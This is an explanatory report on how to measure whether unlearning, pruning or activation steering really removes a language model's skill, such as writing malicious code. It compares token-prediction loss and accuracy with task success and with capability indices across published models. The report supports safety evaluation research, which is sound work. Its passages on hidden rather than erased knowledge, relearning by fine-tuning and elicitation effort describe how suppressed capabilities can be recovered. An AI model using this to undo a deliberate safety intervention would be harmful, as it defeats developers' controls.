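# Measuring capability suppression in language models: token prediction versus task success

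## What is measured and what counts as losing a capability

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it can learn skills its developers may not want it to have, such as writing malicious software. Researchers have developed several methods that try to weaken a chosen skill without affecting the model's other skills. Unlearning changes the trained model so that it loses the skill. Selective pruning is a form of unlearning that deletes the neurons that matter more for the unwanted skill than for everything else. Activation steering leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a vector to its internal activations while it runs. To evaluate any of these methods, researchers must measure the skill before and after, and the measure that takes the least compute is how well the model predicts text from the skill's domain.

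If a model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of program code falls by 20% after such an intervention, the model may still be able to write a working program. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) weakened coding in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, and measured the effect by how accurately it predicted existing code. They did not test whether the steered model could write programs. At the end of the paper, they said they did not know whether a 20% reduction would lower the risk from a model with dangerous coding abilities.

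### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are fragments of text such as a short word with the space before it, part of a longer word, a bracket or a line break. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, a model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks one token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

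To measure prediction, by contrast, the researcher takes a finished text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The correct token then goes into the context for the next position, even if the model's first choice was different, so the model's mistakes don't carry forward. Training uses the same method, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call teacher forcing in *Speech and Language Processing*.

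For a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ, let p(wᵢ) stand for the probability the model gives to token wᵢ after seeing all the tokens before it. The three standard measures are then:

Top-1 accuracy = (number of positions where wᵢ is the model's most probable token) / n

Loss (cross-entropy) L = −(1/n) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂) + … + ln p(wₙ)]

Perplexity = e^L

Perplexity carries the same information as loss on a scale that is easier to picture. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens at every position has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Some authors compute the loss with base-2 logarithms and then raise 2 to that loss, which gives the same perplexity.

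An invented example illustrates all three. A Python function named "total" should return the sum of its inputs a and b, and its body is five tokens long. The table gives the probability of each correct token under an intact model and two damaged versions of it. One damaged version assigns the highest probability to the start of a comment where the line break should be, and the other to a minus sign where the plus should be.

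| Correct next token | Intact | Damaged at the line break | Damaged at the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| + | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| line break | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Top-1 accuracy** | 5/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| **Loss** | 0.291 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| **Perplexity** | 1.34 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The intact model's loss is (0.105 + 0.223 + 0.511 + 0.105 + 0.511) / 5 = 0.291. In either damaged version, one of the 0.511 terms becomes 2.303, the negative logarithm of 0.1, and the average rises to 0.649. Both versions therefore have the same loss and perplexity, and accuracy falls by a fifth in both. But when each version writes the function by always taking its most probable token, the one damaged at the line break produces a correct function with a comment after it, while the one damaged at the operator produces a function that incorrectly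 subtracts.

The measures also have different weaknesses. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) points out that top-1 accuracy depends only on which token the model ranks first. The correct token's probability can therefore fall from 0.95 to 0.4 without changing the score, as long as no other token overtakes it. Loss reflects that drop, but it is an average that a few very bad predictions can dominate. A single correct token given a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum. Perplexity is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because they split the same text into different numbers of tokens. This problem doesn't arise when the same model is compared before and after an intervention.

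People who write competent English can still score poorly at next-token prediction, and would count as badly impaired if it were used as a test of writing. Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token in ordinary web text, and 29% of their 18,530 guesses were right. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%.

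Code is easier to predict than prose. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) reports that OPT-1.3B, another Meta model, has a top-1 accuracy of about 70% on code and 51% on general text. This is probably partly because code contains so many routine tokens. The paper's list of the most common tokens in Python files is full of line breaks, brackets, equals signs, "import", "self", and "License", which comes from the notices at the top of files. Because a model can make many correct predictions on such tokens, the paper also reports variants of the measure. Top-10 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the ten most probable, and "Skip50" leaves out positions where the right token is one of the 50 most common in the dataset.

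Outside research on capability suppression, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a common measure for comparing different AI developers' models. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed to a limit that also matters for measuring suppression. Pretraining loss describes the raw model after its first stage of training. It does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

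### Scores before and after an intervention

Because baselines differ so much between kinds of text, researchers often divide:

Relative accuracy = accuracy after the intervention / accuracy before it

A fall "by a fifth" here means a relative accuracy of 0.8. For OPT-1.3B, that would lower accuracy on code from 70% to about 56%, which is still above the intact model's accuracy on general text. A fall of 20 percentage points would be larger, leaving about 50%, a relative accuracy of 0.72. A relative accuracy of 0.8 does not mean that four fifths of the skill remain. No point on the scale corresponds to "cannot program", since even a rule that always predicts the most common token will be right some of the time.

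Damaging the whole model would also lower its coding score, so experimenters measure performance on both a forget set, where it should fall, and a retain set, where it should stay the same. Papers usually plot one against the other. Pochinkov and Schoots put the drop in forget accuracy on the vertical axis and the drop in retain accuracy on the horizontal axis, with a dot for each of 50 rounds of pruning. Van der Weij and colleagues plot relative accuracy on code against relative accuracy on text, with a dot for each strength of the steering vector. One dot, for a vector added at layer 15, shows 60% on code and 80% on text. A diagonal line marks equal damage to both, and a method is more selective the further its dots lie from that line on the side where the forget set loses more accuracy.

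Such a plot is good evidence that suppression is selective in its effect on token prediction. It does not measure task success, since both axes count correctly predicted tokens, and it can only show side effects on the kinds of text in the retain set.

### Tasks scored by their result

A downstream task is a job scored by its outcome. These tasks can be roughly ranked in levels, and each level requires something that predicting a given text does not.

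Multiple-choice tests are the task measure closest to token prediction. MMLU, a widely used set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, offers four answers to each question, and the tester can check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. The model predicts a single token, but that token depends on the content of the question, whereas most tokens in running text depend on grammar and habit. Random guessing scores about 25%. A fall towards that level may mean that the model has lost knowledge, or that the intervention has broken its handling of the format. In a separate experiment with two-option questions, van der Weij and colleagues found that steering too hard made the model give nearly the same answer every time. They took this as a sign of an incapable model and discarded those settings.

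When answers are free-form, the model has no options to choose from and has to continue from its own output. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it might produce "Charles" and then, with "Charles" in the context, "Darwin". An early error stays in the context and affects what follows. But many wordings are acceptable, so a model can predict a particular reference answer poorly and still answer correctly. A person or a program has to decide which answers count as correct.

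A programming task can be scored by running the model's program against tests. Variable names, comments and layout then don't affect the score, though they make up a good part of what token prediction measures, while a single wrong operator can make the whole program fail. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, a position paper without experiments, Yang (2025) proposes a stricter test. The experimenter would make a model unlearn a known algorithm for finding a word inside a longer text, along with every explanation, template and paraphrase of it. The model would then have to devise an efficient method from first principles, which would be checked for running time and against hidden test cases. A model that passed would still be able to do the task despite having lost the textbook material, but a test of token prediction on that material would show only the loss.

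The last category is long agent tasks, in which the model uses software to read files, run commands and see the results over many steps. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, requires it to repair real faults in existing software projects. The model has to decide what to look at and notice when something has failed. Errors can accumulate over such a run, but the model can also fix them, since running its own tests may lead it to discover the minus sign and replace it. It is therefore hard to guess from a prediction score alone whether a weakened model will do better or worse on a long task than on a short one.

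### Suppression, removal and usable capability

When a model fails one of these tasks after an intervention, the skill may have been suppressed or removed. A suppressed skill no longer shows in the model's behaviour, but the mechanism that produces it is still there. If the skill has been removed, that mechanism is gone, and regaining the skill takes about as much training as learning it from scratch.

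Papers differ slightly in how they distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of unlearning, sorts methods by their aim. Removal-intended methods change the model's parameters, typically by training it to do worse on the forget set, while suppression-intended methods may act on the input, the internal state or the output. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts methods by result and includes a middle level, where knowledge is weakened inside the model but not entirely gone. It places most methods based on gradient training at the lowest level, behavioural suppression, which holds only against someone limited to standard queries.

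Sorting methods by result is more useful than sorting them by aim, because the two can differ. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that widely used unlearning methods, which are meant to erase the target knowledge, instead give rise to neurons that hide it. Activation steering can only suppress a capability, because switching off the steering vector restores the original model. Pruning might come closer to erasure, since it deletes neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesise that methods like theirs are more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it, but they did not measure how much retraining would restore the skill, because of the cost.

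The definition of removal calls for a relearning test, in which the experimenter fine-tunes the weakened model (trains it a little further) and records how much performance returns and how fast. The natural comparison is a model that never learned the skill, which *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes as a gold standard. If the weakened model needs about as much data and computation as the untaught one to reach a given score, the skill had been removed. If it needs only a hundredth as much, most of the skill was still there. Results between these two indicate partial removal.

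Whether a skill is still inside a model is of less practical interest than what someone could get out of it. Usable capability is what a model can achieve on downstream tasks under a stated amount of elicitation effort, and elicitation covers prompting, repeated sampling, tools, fine-tuning and any other work meant to bring out the best performance. One can write it as a function with a budget in it:

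U(model, task, E) = the best score anyone can reach on the task with elicitation effort of at most E

The definition has to include the budget E. Even a small change to the prompt can change a score. Adding a few worked examples usually helps, and Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers can help too, apparently because they show the model what form the answer should take. Enough fine-tuning will teach a skill to a model that never had it, so with no limit on E almost every capability would count as present. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests matching the effort to what a motivated bad actor would put in. It says there is no clear boundary, since some further improvement is always possible, and treats the right amount as an open question.

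Published evaluations often leave out the budget. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited thousands of papers that test language models and found that only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether the reasoning mode was on. In their view, a capability claim that omits the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration. In their worked example on SWE-bench Verified, switching to a weaker scaffold (the software around the model that feeds it files and runs its commands) leaves 53% of the score. They acknowledge that this figure overstates the scaffold's effect, because the model also differs between the two scores.

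So the developer with the 20% drop in prediction still has to find out whether the model can no longer do the work when the user puts in a stated level of effort. If it can't, the developer also has to find out how much effort it would take to restore the skill.

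## What a drop in token prediction implies in theory

Whether a program works usually depends on a small number of its tokens. A 20% drop in top-1 accuracy can therefore leave a model's programs as good as they were or break nearly all of them, depending on which tokens it affects.

### A program with ten decisive tokens

Suppose a program is 100 tokens long and 10 of those tokens are decisive, meaning that a wrong operator, index or function call at any of them makes the program fail. The other 90 tokens are variable names, comments and layout, where many choices would work. The intact model has a 0.98 chance of choosing correctly at each decisive position. If errors at different positions are independent, the chance of a working program is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

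Now suppose the model's top-1 accuracy on existing programs of this kind is 70%, and an intervention lowers it to 56%. The table shows two ways this could happen, followed by an intervention that harms only the decisive tokens.

| Where the damage falls | Accuracy on decisive tokens | Accuracy on other tokens | Average accuracy | Working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (intact model) | 98% | 67% | 70% | 82% |
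| Names, comments and layout only | 98% | 51% | 56% | 82% |
| Every kind of token loses a fifth | 78.4% | 53.5% | 56% | 9% |
| Decisive tokens only | 78% | 67% | 68% | 8% |

The average is not enough to determine how many correct predictions on decisive tokens were lost. A fall from 70% to 56% removes 14 correct predictions per program, and only 9.8 of the original 70 were on decisive tokens. The 14 lost predictions could include all of those or none of them.

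In the last row, average accuracy falls by two points and the model loses nine tenths of its working programs. If accuracy on each decisive token fell from 98% to about 91%, the success rate would halve, but average accuracy would drop by only 0.7 points. Experimenters hope to see drops this small on the retain set, so such a drop could hide the loss of a skill they meant to keep.

Researchers have found decisive tokens in the output of real models. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small model from Microsoft, calls them pivotal tokens and identifies them by the sharp change each one makes in the chance of a correct solution. Many lead the model towards a less promising method without being mistakes in themselves. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), an error on one of a few "critical tokens" always led to a wrong answer. The pretrained model's predictions were also much less certain for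 these tokens than for the rest of its output.

Other tokens hardly affect whether an answer is correct, however improbable they are. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined the first tokens of answers to grade-school maths problems by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth most likely about 0.000013, yet the share of correct answers was nearly the same whichever token came first. If a reference answer began with a token that improbable, the token would add about 11 to the sum of log losses, compared with 0.4 for the most likely one.

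*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) found that neither a token's prediction loss nor its frequency predicted whether it mattered to task results. The paper examined tokens on which a model trained to imitate another persistently failed to match it. Only 3.5% of those tested affected the result on a maths benchmark and 1.5% on a test of following instructions, and no token was strongly important on both. The list of important tokens is tentative, because testing 200 candidates would turn up about ten by chance alone.

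*Sirius* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making models more efficient, reports a case close to the table's last row. It tested a method that uses only the neurons most relevant to the current prompt. With about half the neurons in its feed-forward layers switched off, Llama 3 8B still proposed tokens that the full model accepted 89% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but its score on those problems fell from 75.5% to 38.6%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks scored by running the code, its score fell from 56% to 20.7%. The reasoning was usually sound until a few wrong tokens in the middle threw it off, and the maths score recovered fully when the full model corrected 11% of the tokens. Acceptance by the full model is not the same as accuracy on a human text, but both are averages over tokens, so both can hide a few errors that ruin an answer.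 Acceptance was only 71% on ordinary web text, so by this measure maths was better preserved than ordinary text.

### Correlated errors, retries and repair

Multiplying the ten probabilities is valid only if errors are independent. When every kind of token loses a fifth, success could be as high as 78%, the accuracy on a single decisive token, if errors tend to cluster in the same programs. If errors tend to fall in different programs, success could be zero.

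Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real errors do cluster, because after a wrong decisive token the model goes on in a way that is consistent with the mistake. They were responding to a well-known argument that long outputs are bound to fail, since even a 1% error rate leaves a 100-token text only a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of being fully correct. They replace the single error rate with two:

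P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. The example above uses this formula with n = 100, k = 10, e_key = 0.02 and e_non = 0, because errors on the other tokens do no harm. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are key, which makes ten in a hundred plausible. But they define key tokens as those that depend on distant context or general knowledge, which are not quite the same as the tokens that decide whether a program works. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark.

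A model that can run its program against tests gets more than one attempt. If the attempts are independent and the tests catch every failure, the chance that at least one of m attempts works is 1 − (1 − s)^m, where s is the chance that a single attempt works. For the model with s = 9%, this chance is 60% with ten attempts, and it takes about 19 attempts to match the intact model's 82% on a single attempt. Repairing a program can be quicker than starting again because it keeps the parts that already work. If each round of testing lets the model fix half of its remaining decisive errors without adding new ones, success rises from 9% to 32% after one round and to 76% after three.

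Retries help only if the attempts fail in different ways. Arbuzov and colleagues cite earlier work in which taking the majority answer from several samples raised a model's GSM8K score by 17.9 points. They note that voting works for slips in reasoning but not for missing facts, where every sample makes the same error. An intervention that blocks the name of an essential function would make every attempt fail, unless the model found a way to do without it.

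According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), choosing the best of many attempts works only if the model still places enough probability on good responses, and cross-entropy can be a poor measure of whether it does. A model with 9% success needs about 11 attempts on average to produce a working program. If the probability of each of the ten decisive tokens fell to 25%, only about one program in a million would work, and retrying would be hopeless for most users.

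### Predicting a human's text and writing one's own

So far the example has assumed that a token is equally likely to be right whether the model is predicting someone else's program or writing its own. In practice the two differ, and accuracy at prediction can understate or overstate accuracy at writing. A model that would have named a variable "count" loses a point when the programmer wrote "total", though both names work. But the programmer has also made many of the hard decisions already, and continuing a sorting algorithm from its first lines is easier than choosing one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) urges researchers to distinguish prediction under teacher forcing from generation.

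Skill at predicting tokens can differ widely from skill at writing, as the low scores of human players in Shlegeris and colleagues' guessing game show. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, scored higher than every player. The players' unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, because the models' lead shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, which were 62% of the total.

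A second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model. They rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, using 11 levels from 1% to 99%. From 1,640 comparisons over 120 passages, the researchers estimated that people have a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough because it assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and because people's difficulty in giving well-calibrated odds probably accounts for part of the result.

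Even so, people write more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. In the forum post that preceded the paper, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, they add that prediction largely means guessing sentence structure and word choice, which most applications don't need. Newer models have widened their lead over humans at prediction. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the lead to memory. A model is more likely than most readers to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and it can recall a name from thousands of words earlier.

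However, the human results are only weak evidence that a model can get worse at prediction and keep its skill. People do not write by sampling from the probabilities that the game measured, but a language model does, so any change in its probabilities also changes what it is likely to write. Also, if an intervention lowered a model's prediction accuracy by making it forget facts, its score would move closer to a human player's, but it would do worse on tasks that need those facts.

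### Worse scores with nearly the same output

A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text with such a token, however well it predicts the other tokens, because −ln 0 is infinite. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) points out in a footnote that such a model can still be arbitrarily capable. When programming, it would write "length" instead of "size", and step through two lists by position instead of calling Python's zip function. Its top-1 accuracy would fall by no more than the share of tokens in the test text that contain the letter.

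The infinite loss also depends on the probability being exactly zero. If the model gave those tokens a probability of one in a trillion instead, and one token in 500 contained a Z, the loss would rise by only about 0.05, though the model would behave practically the same way.

Loss can also rise without any change in the model's first choices. Suppose an intervention takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for three candidate tokens then become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. If the first token is correct, the loss at that position rises from 0.22 to 0.52. The order of the tokens has not changed, so top-1 accuracy stays the same, and a model that always takes its most probable token writes the same programs. A model that samples tokens according to their probabilities would make more errors, but a user who controls the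 sampling settings can reverse the change by lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities.

For the same reason, a less accurate model can have better perplexity than a more accurate one. Suppose one model ranks the correct token first at every position but gives it a probability of only 0.4, while another gives the correct token 0.95 at eight positions out of ten and 0.05 at the other two. The first has perfect top-1 accuracy and a perplexity of 2.5. The second is wrong a fifth of the time but has a better perplexity, about 1.9. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses such cases mathematically. It also proves that if a transformer (the standard design for language models) predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, then under certain conditions there must be another that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity.

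### From log probability to a multiple-choice answer

The connection between prediction and task success should be tightest in multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated why the connection is loose even there. They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question they calculated how closely the model's score followed the amount of computation used in training, and they repeated the calculation at each step between log probability and accuracy:

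1. Take the log probability of the correct option, ln p(correct). This value belongs to a single question, unlike the average loss on domain text.
2. Convert it to a probability, p(correct). The conversion keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations do not change.
3. Divide by the total probability of the available options: share(correct) = p(correct) / [p(option 1) + p(option 2) + …].
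4. Score 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation between log probability and training computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After step 3, only about 40% had a correlation that high, and step 4 weakened it further.

Step 3 does so much damage because its result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose an intervention halves the probability of the correct option, from 0.04 to 0.02. If it also halves the probability of every wrong option, each option's share of the total stays the same, and so does the answer. If the strongest wrong option stays at 0.03, a correct answer becomes a wrong one. If the wrong options all lose more than half their probability, the correct option's share rises even though its log probability has fallen. In the models that Schaeffer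 and colleagues tested, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct one.

Step 4 then turns the correct option's share into a right or wrong answer. With four options, the model is always right if that share is above 50% and always wrong if it is below 25%. Between 25% and 50%, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. At 40%, for example, the model is right if the remaining 60% is spread evenly over the three wrong options, and wrong if it all falls on one of them.

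Schaeffer and colleagues explain that these effects don't cancel out over a large test because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only when one of them is probable enough to compete with the correct option. The Brier score, a smoother measure based on squared errors in the shares, did not restore the link either, because it also depends on the wrong options.

The correlations come from models trained with different amounts of computation, so we can't assume the 90% and 40% hold for a single model before and after an intervention. But the four steps are the same in both cases. Predicting how an intervention will change a multiple-choice score requires the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, which the loss on domain text does not contain.

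### Why a large drop may still mean lost skill

These examples show what is possible rather than what usually happens. A model uses the same network to predict a text and to write one, and Pachocki describes most other AI training techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. *The Coverage Principle* gives some mathematical support for a link between prediction and capability, showing that training on next-token prediction implicitly moves a model towards giving good responses more probability. Among ordinary models the link is fairly close. In 19 open-weight models, Ivanov found that perplexity and release date together explain 90% of the variation in a combined capability score. The release date is needed because later training also adds skill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2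 differ little in perplexity despite almost three years of progress.

The best argument for suppression is that a large drop would be harmless only if the intervention were remarkably precise. In the 100-token program, it would have to remove 14 correct predictions without affecting the ten decisive tokens. Neither adding a vector to the activations nor deleting neurons includes a step that separates operators from comments. Even if the decisive tokens lost only 5% of their accuracy while average accuracy fell by 20%, success would drop from 82% to 49%.

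The argument is stronger when the test text is varied. A new habit, such as writing longer comments, might explain a drop on one programmer's code. But under teacher forcing, the context shows each author's conventions, and an intact model adapts to them. A large drop across many authors and projects suggests that the model has become worse at using its context. It needs that same ability when it writes its own code, for example to call a function that it defined forty lines earlier.

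How far this holds depends on which predictions are easiest to disturb. These are the ones where the model's top two tokens are nearly tied. If the leading token has a probability of 0.35 and the next one 0.30, shifting the odds between them by a factor of 1.2 is enough to change the model's first choice. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, it takes a factor of about 100. Names and comments often involve near-ties, so mild damage throughout the network could lower accuracy noticeably without changing the decisive choices about which the model is confident. But in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, the model was unusually uncertain about the critical tokens, so those would be among the first to change.

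The argument is weaker for unlearning methods that directly train a model to have high loss on the forget set. Such training rewards any change that raises the loss, such as avoiding the letter Z or flattening the probabilities. Scoring the unlearned model by its probabilities would then count these changes as success.

### What each pattern of drops supports

| Pattern after the intervention | Reasonable inference | What remains open |
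|---|---|---|
| Loss rises, top-1 accuracy stays the same | Most first choices are intact; flatter probabilities or a few very improbable tokens may explain the rise | Whether the few choices that changed were decisive |
| Accuracy falls mainly on names, comments and layout | There is little evidence of lost skill | Whether the model still chooses a workable method when it writes its own program |
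| Accuracy falls by a similar proportion on every kind of token | Success on a single attempt has probably fallen sharply, and more so for longer programs | Success with retries and repair |
| Average accuracy falls by a point or two | Almost nothing follows about task success | Whether the loss is concentrated on decisive tokens |
| Accuracy falls equally on the forget set and the retain set | The damage is general, at least on the texts tested | Which tasks it affects most |
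| Accuracy falls to that of always guessing the most common token | The model can hardly write in the domain as it now runs | Whether the skill has been suppressed or removed |

A 20% drop reported as a single average is consistent with both the second and third rows. Reporting accuracy separately for operators, function calls, names and comments would help distinguish them, but only roughly, because the tokens that matter differ from task to task. Running programs that the model writes is a more direct test.

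## Prediction loss and task scores across ordinary models

Among models that nobody has weakened on purpose, those that predict text better usually do better on tasks. Anyone who takes a rise in prediction loss to mean a drop in ability relies on this pattern. The evidence for it grew considerably in late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published the losses of their own models.

### Two studies from 2024

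In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested them at intervals during training. Small and large models with the same loss had about the same scores, even though the small ones needed much more text to reach that loss. On some benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and scores rose as loss fell further.

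Huang and colleagues (2024) studied about 30 public models from different organisations in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. The researchers measured how many bits per character each model needed for general web text, code and mathematical papers, and compared this with its average score on benchmarks in the matching area. The relationship was close to linear in all three areas, with correlations of about −0.95.

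The general trend held in later work, but the rule that equal loss means equal scores failed for reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The losses are for the base models, before reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion by the team behind that model, quotes the reason for using this code. OpenAI knows that it "is not out there", so a model can't have memorised it from public sources. The team joked that a model is its "monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

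GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.732.

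The differences in loss look tiny for such a change in ability. The losses use natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) was 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still correlates with the performance people perceive in real use.

If someone pruned the model with a loss of 0.76 until its loss on the same code rose to 0.99, OpenAI's record would suggest that it could program about as well as GPT-3.5. The record would support that conclusion only if loss and programming ability were closely related and pruning didn't change that relationship.

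Even for unpruned models, nobody could have used the loss scale to list in advance what a model at a given loss can do. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Loss and ability have also improved at different speeds. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The later rate is about seven times the earlier one, though 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. METR found no comparable speed-up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.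 Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150.

In an earlier period, the index rose faster while the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. Epoch AI, which produces the index, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses but score about 126 and 152 on the index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

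### Ivanov's 19 open-weight models

OpenAI's record covers one company and one kind of text. Ivanov tested the relation on models whose weights anyone can download, and did so on several kinds of text. He took every reasoning model that had both a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an available base model, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on the machine. The remaining 19 came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. To these he fitted a linear equation:

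Index score ≈ a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The fit explains 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), but R² doesn't show how much loss and release date each contribute. The errors' standard deviation is still about a third of the scores' (√0.10 ≈ 0.32). A wide spread of model sizes also makes a high R² easier to reach.

The coefficient c is 6.9 index points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two models have the same base loss but were released 18 months apart, the later one should therefore score about 10 points higher, which is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so gains at fixed loss were 52% of that rate, with a wide interval of 35% to 75%. Restricting the data to one developer's models could change the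 estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the margin of error of every variant he tried.

Post-training and longer reasoning when answering are the most likely sources of the gains at fixed loss. But the equation can't separate their effects from those of other changes, such as developers getting better at preparing models for the benchmarks in the index.

Ivanov measured loss on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material). Each mix combined three datasets, and all the text was written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly with one another, and the main result hardly changed with the choice of mix. The agreement was sometimes weaker on single datasets. Ivanov is unsure whether any of this applies to closed models. He infers that, if it does, the shared limit on loss that Pachocki suggested to pace AI development could at most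 halve the speed of progress.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with the losses of Anthropic's own models. He accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. His best evidence is finished models that differ in ability though their base models have nearly the same loss. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reports them, and the last column adds Epoch AI's published scores. Anthropic computes its own version of the index. Each company also measures loss on its own data in its own units, so losses in the upper four rows can't be compared with those in the lower three.

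| Model | Loss of the base model | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rises by 22 points while the loss falls by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o1 or o3, but it also has a lower score than either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same numbers. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's never differ by more than about two points, and they rank the models in the same order. Because Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's, this agreement supports the scores more than the method. Epoch AI's roughly 90% interval for GPT-4.5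 ends at 139 and its interval for o3 begins at 144, so the gap between the two models is too large to be benchmark noise.

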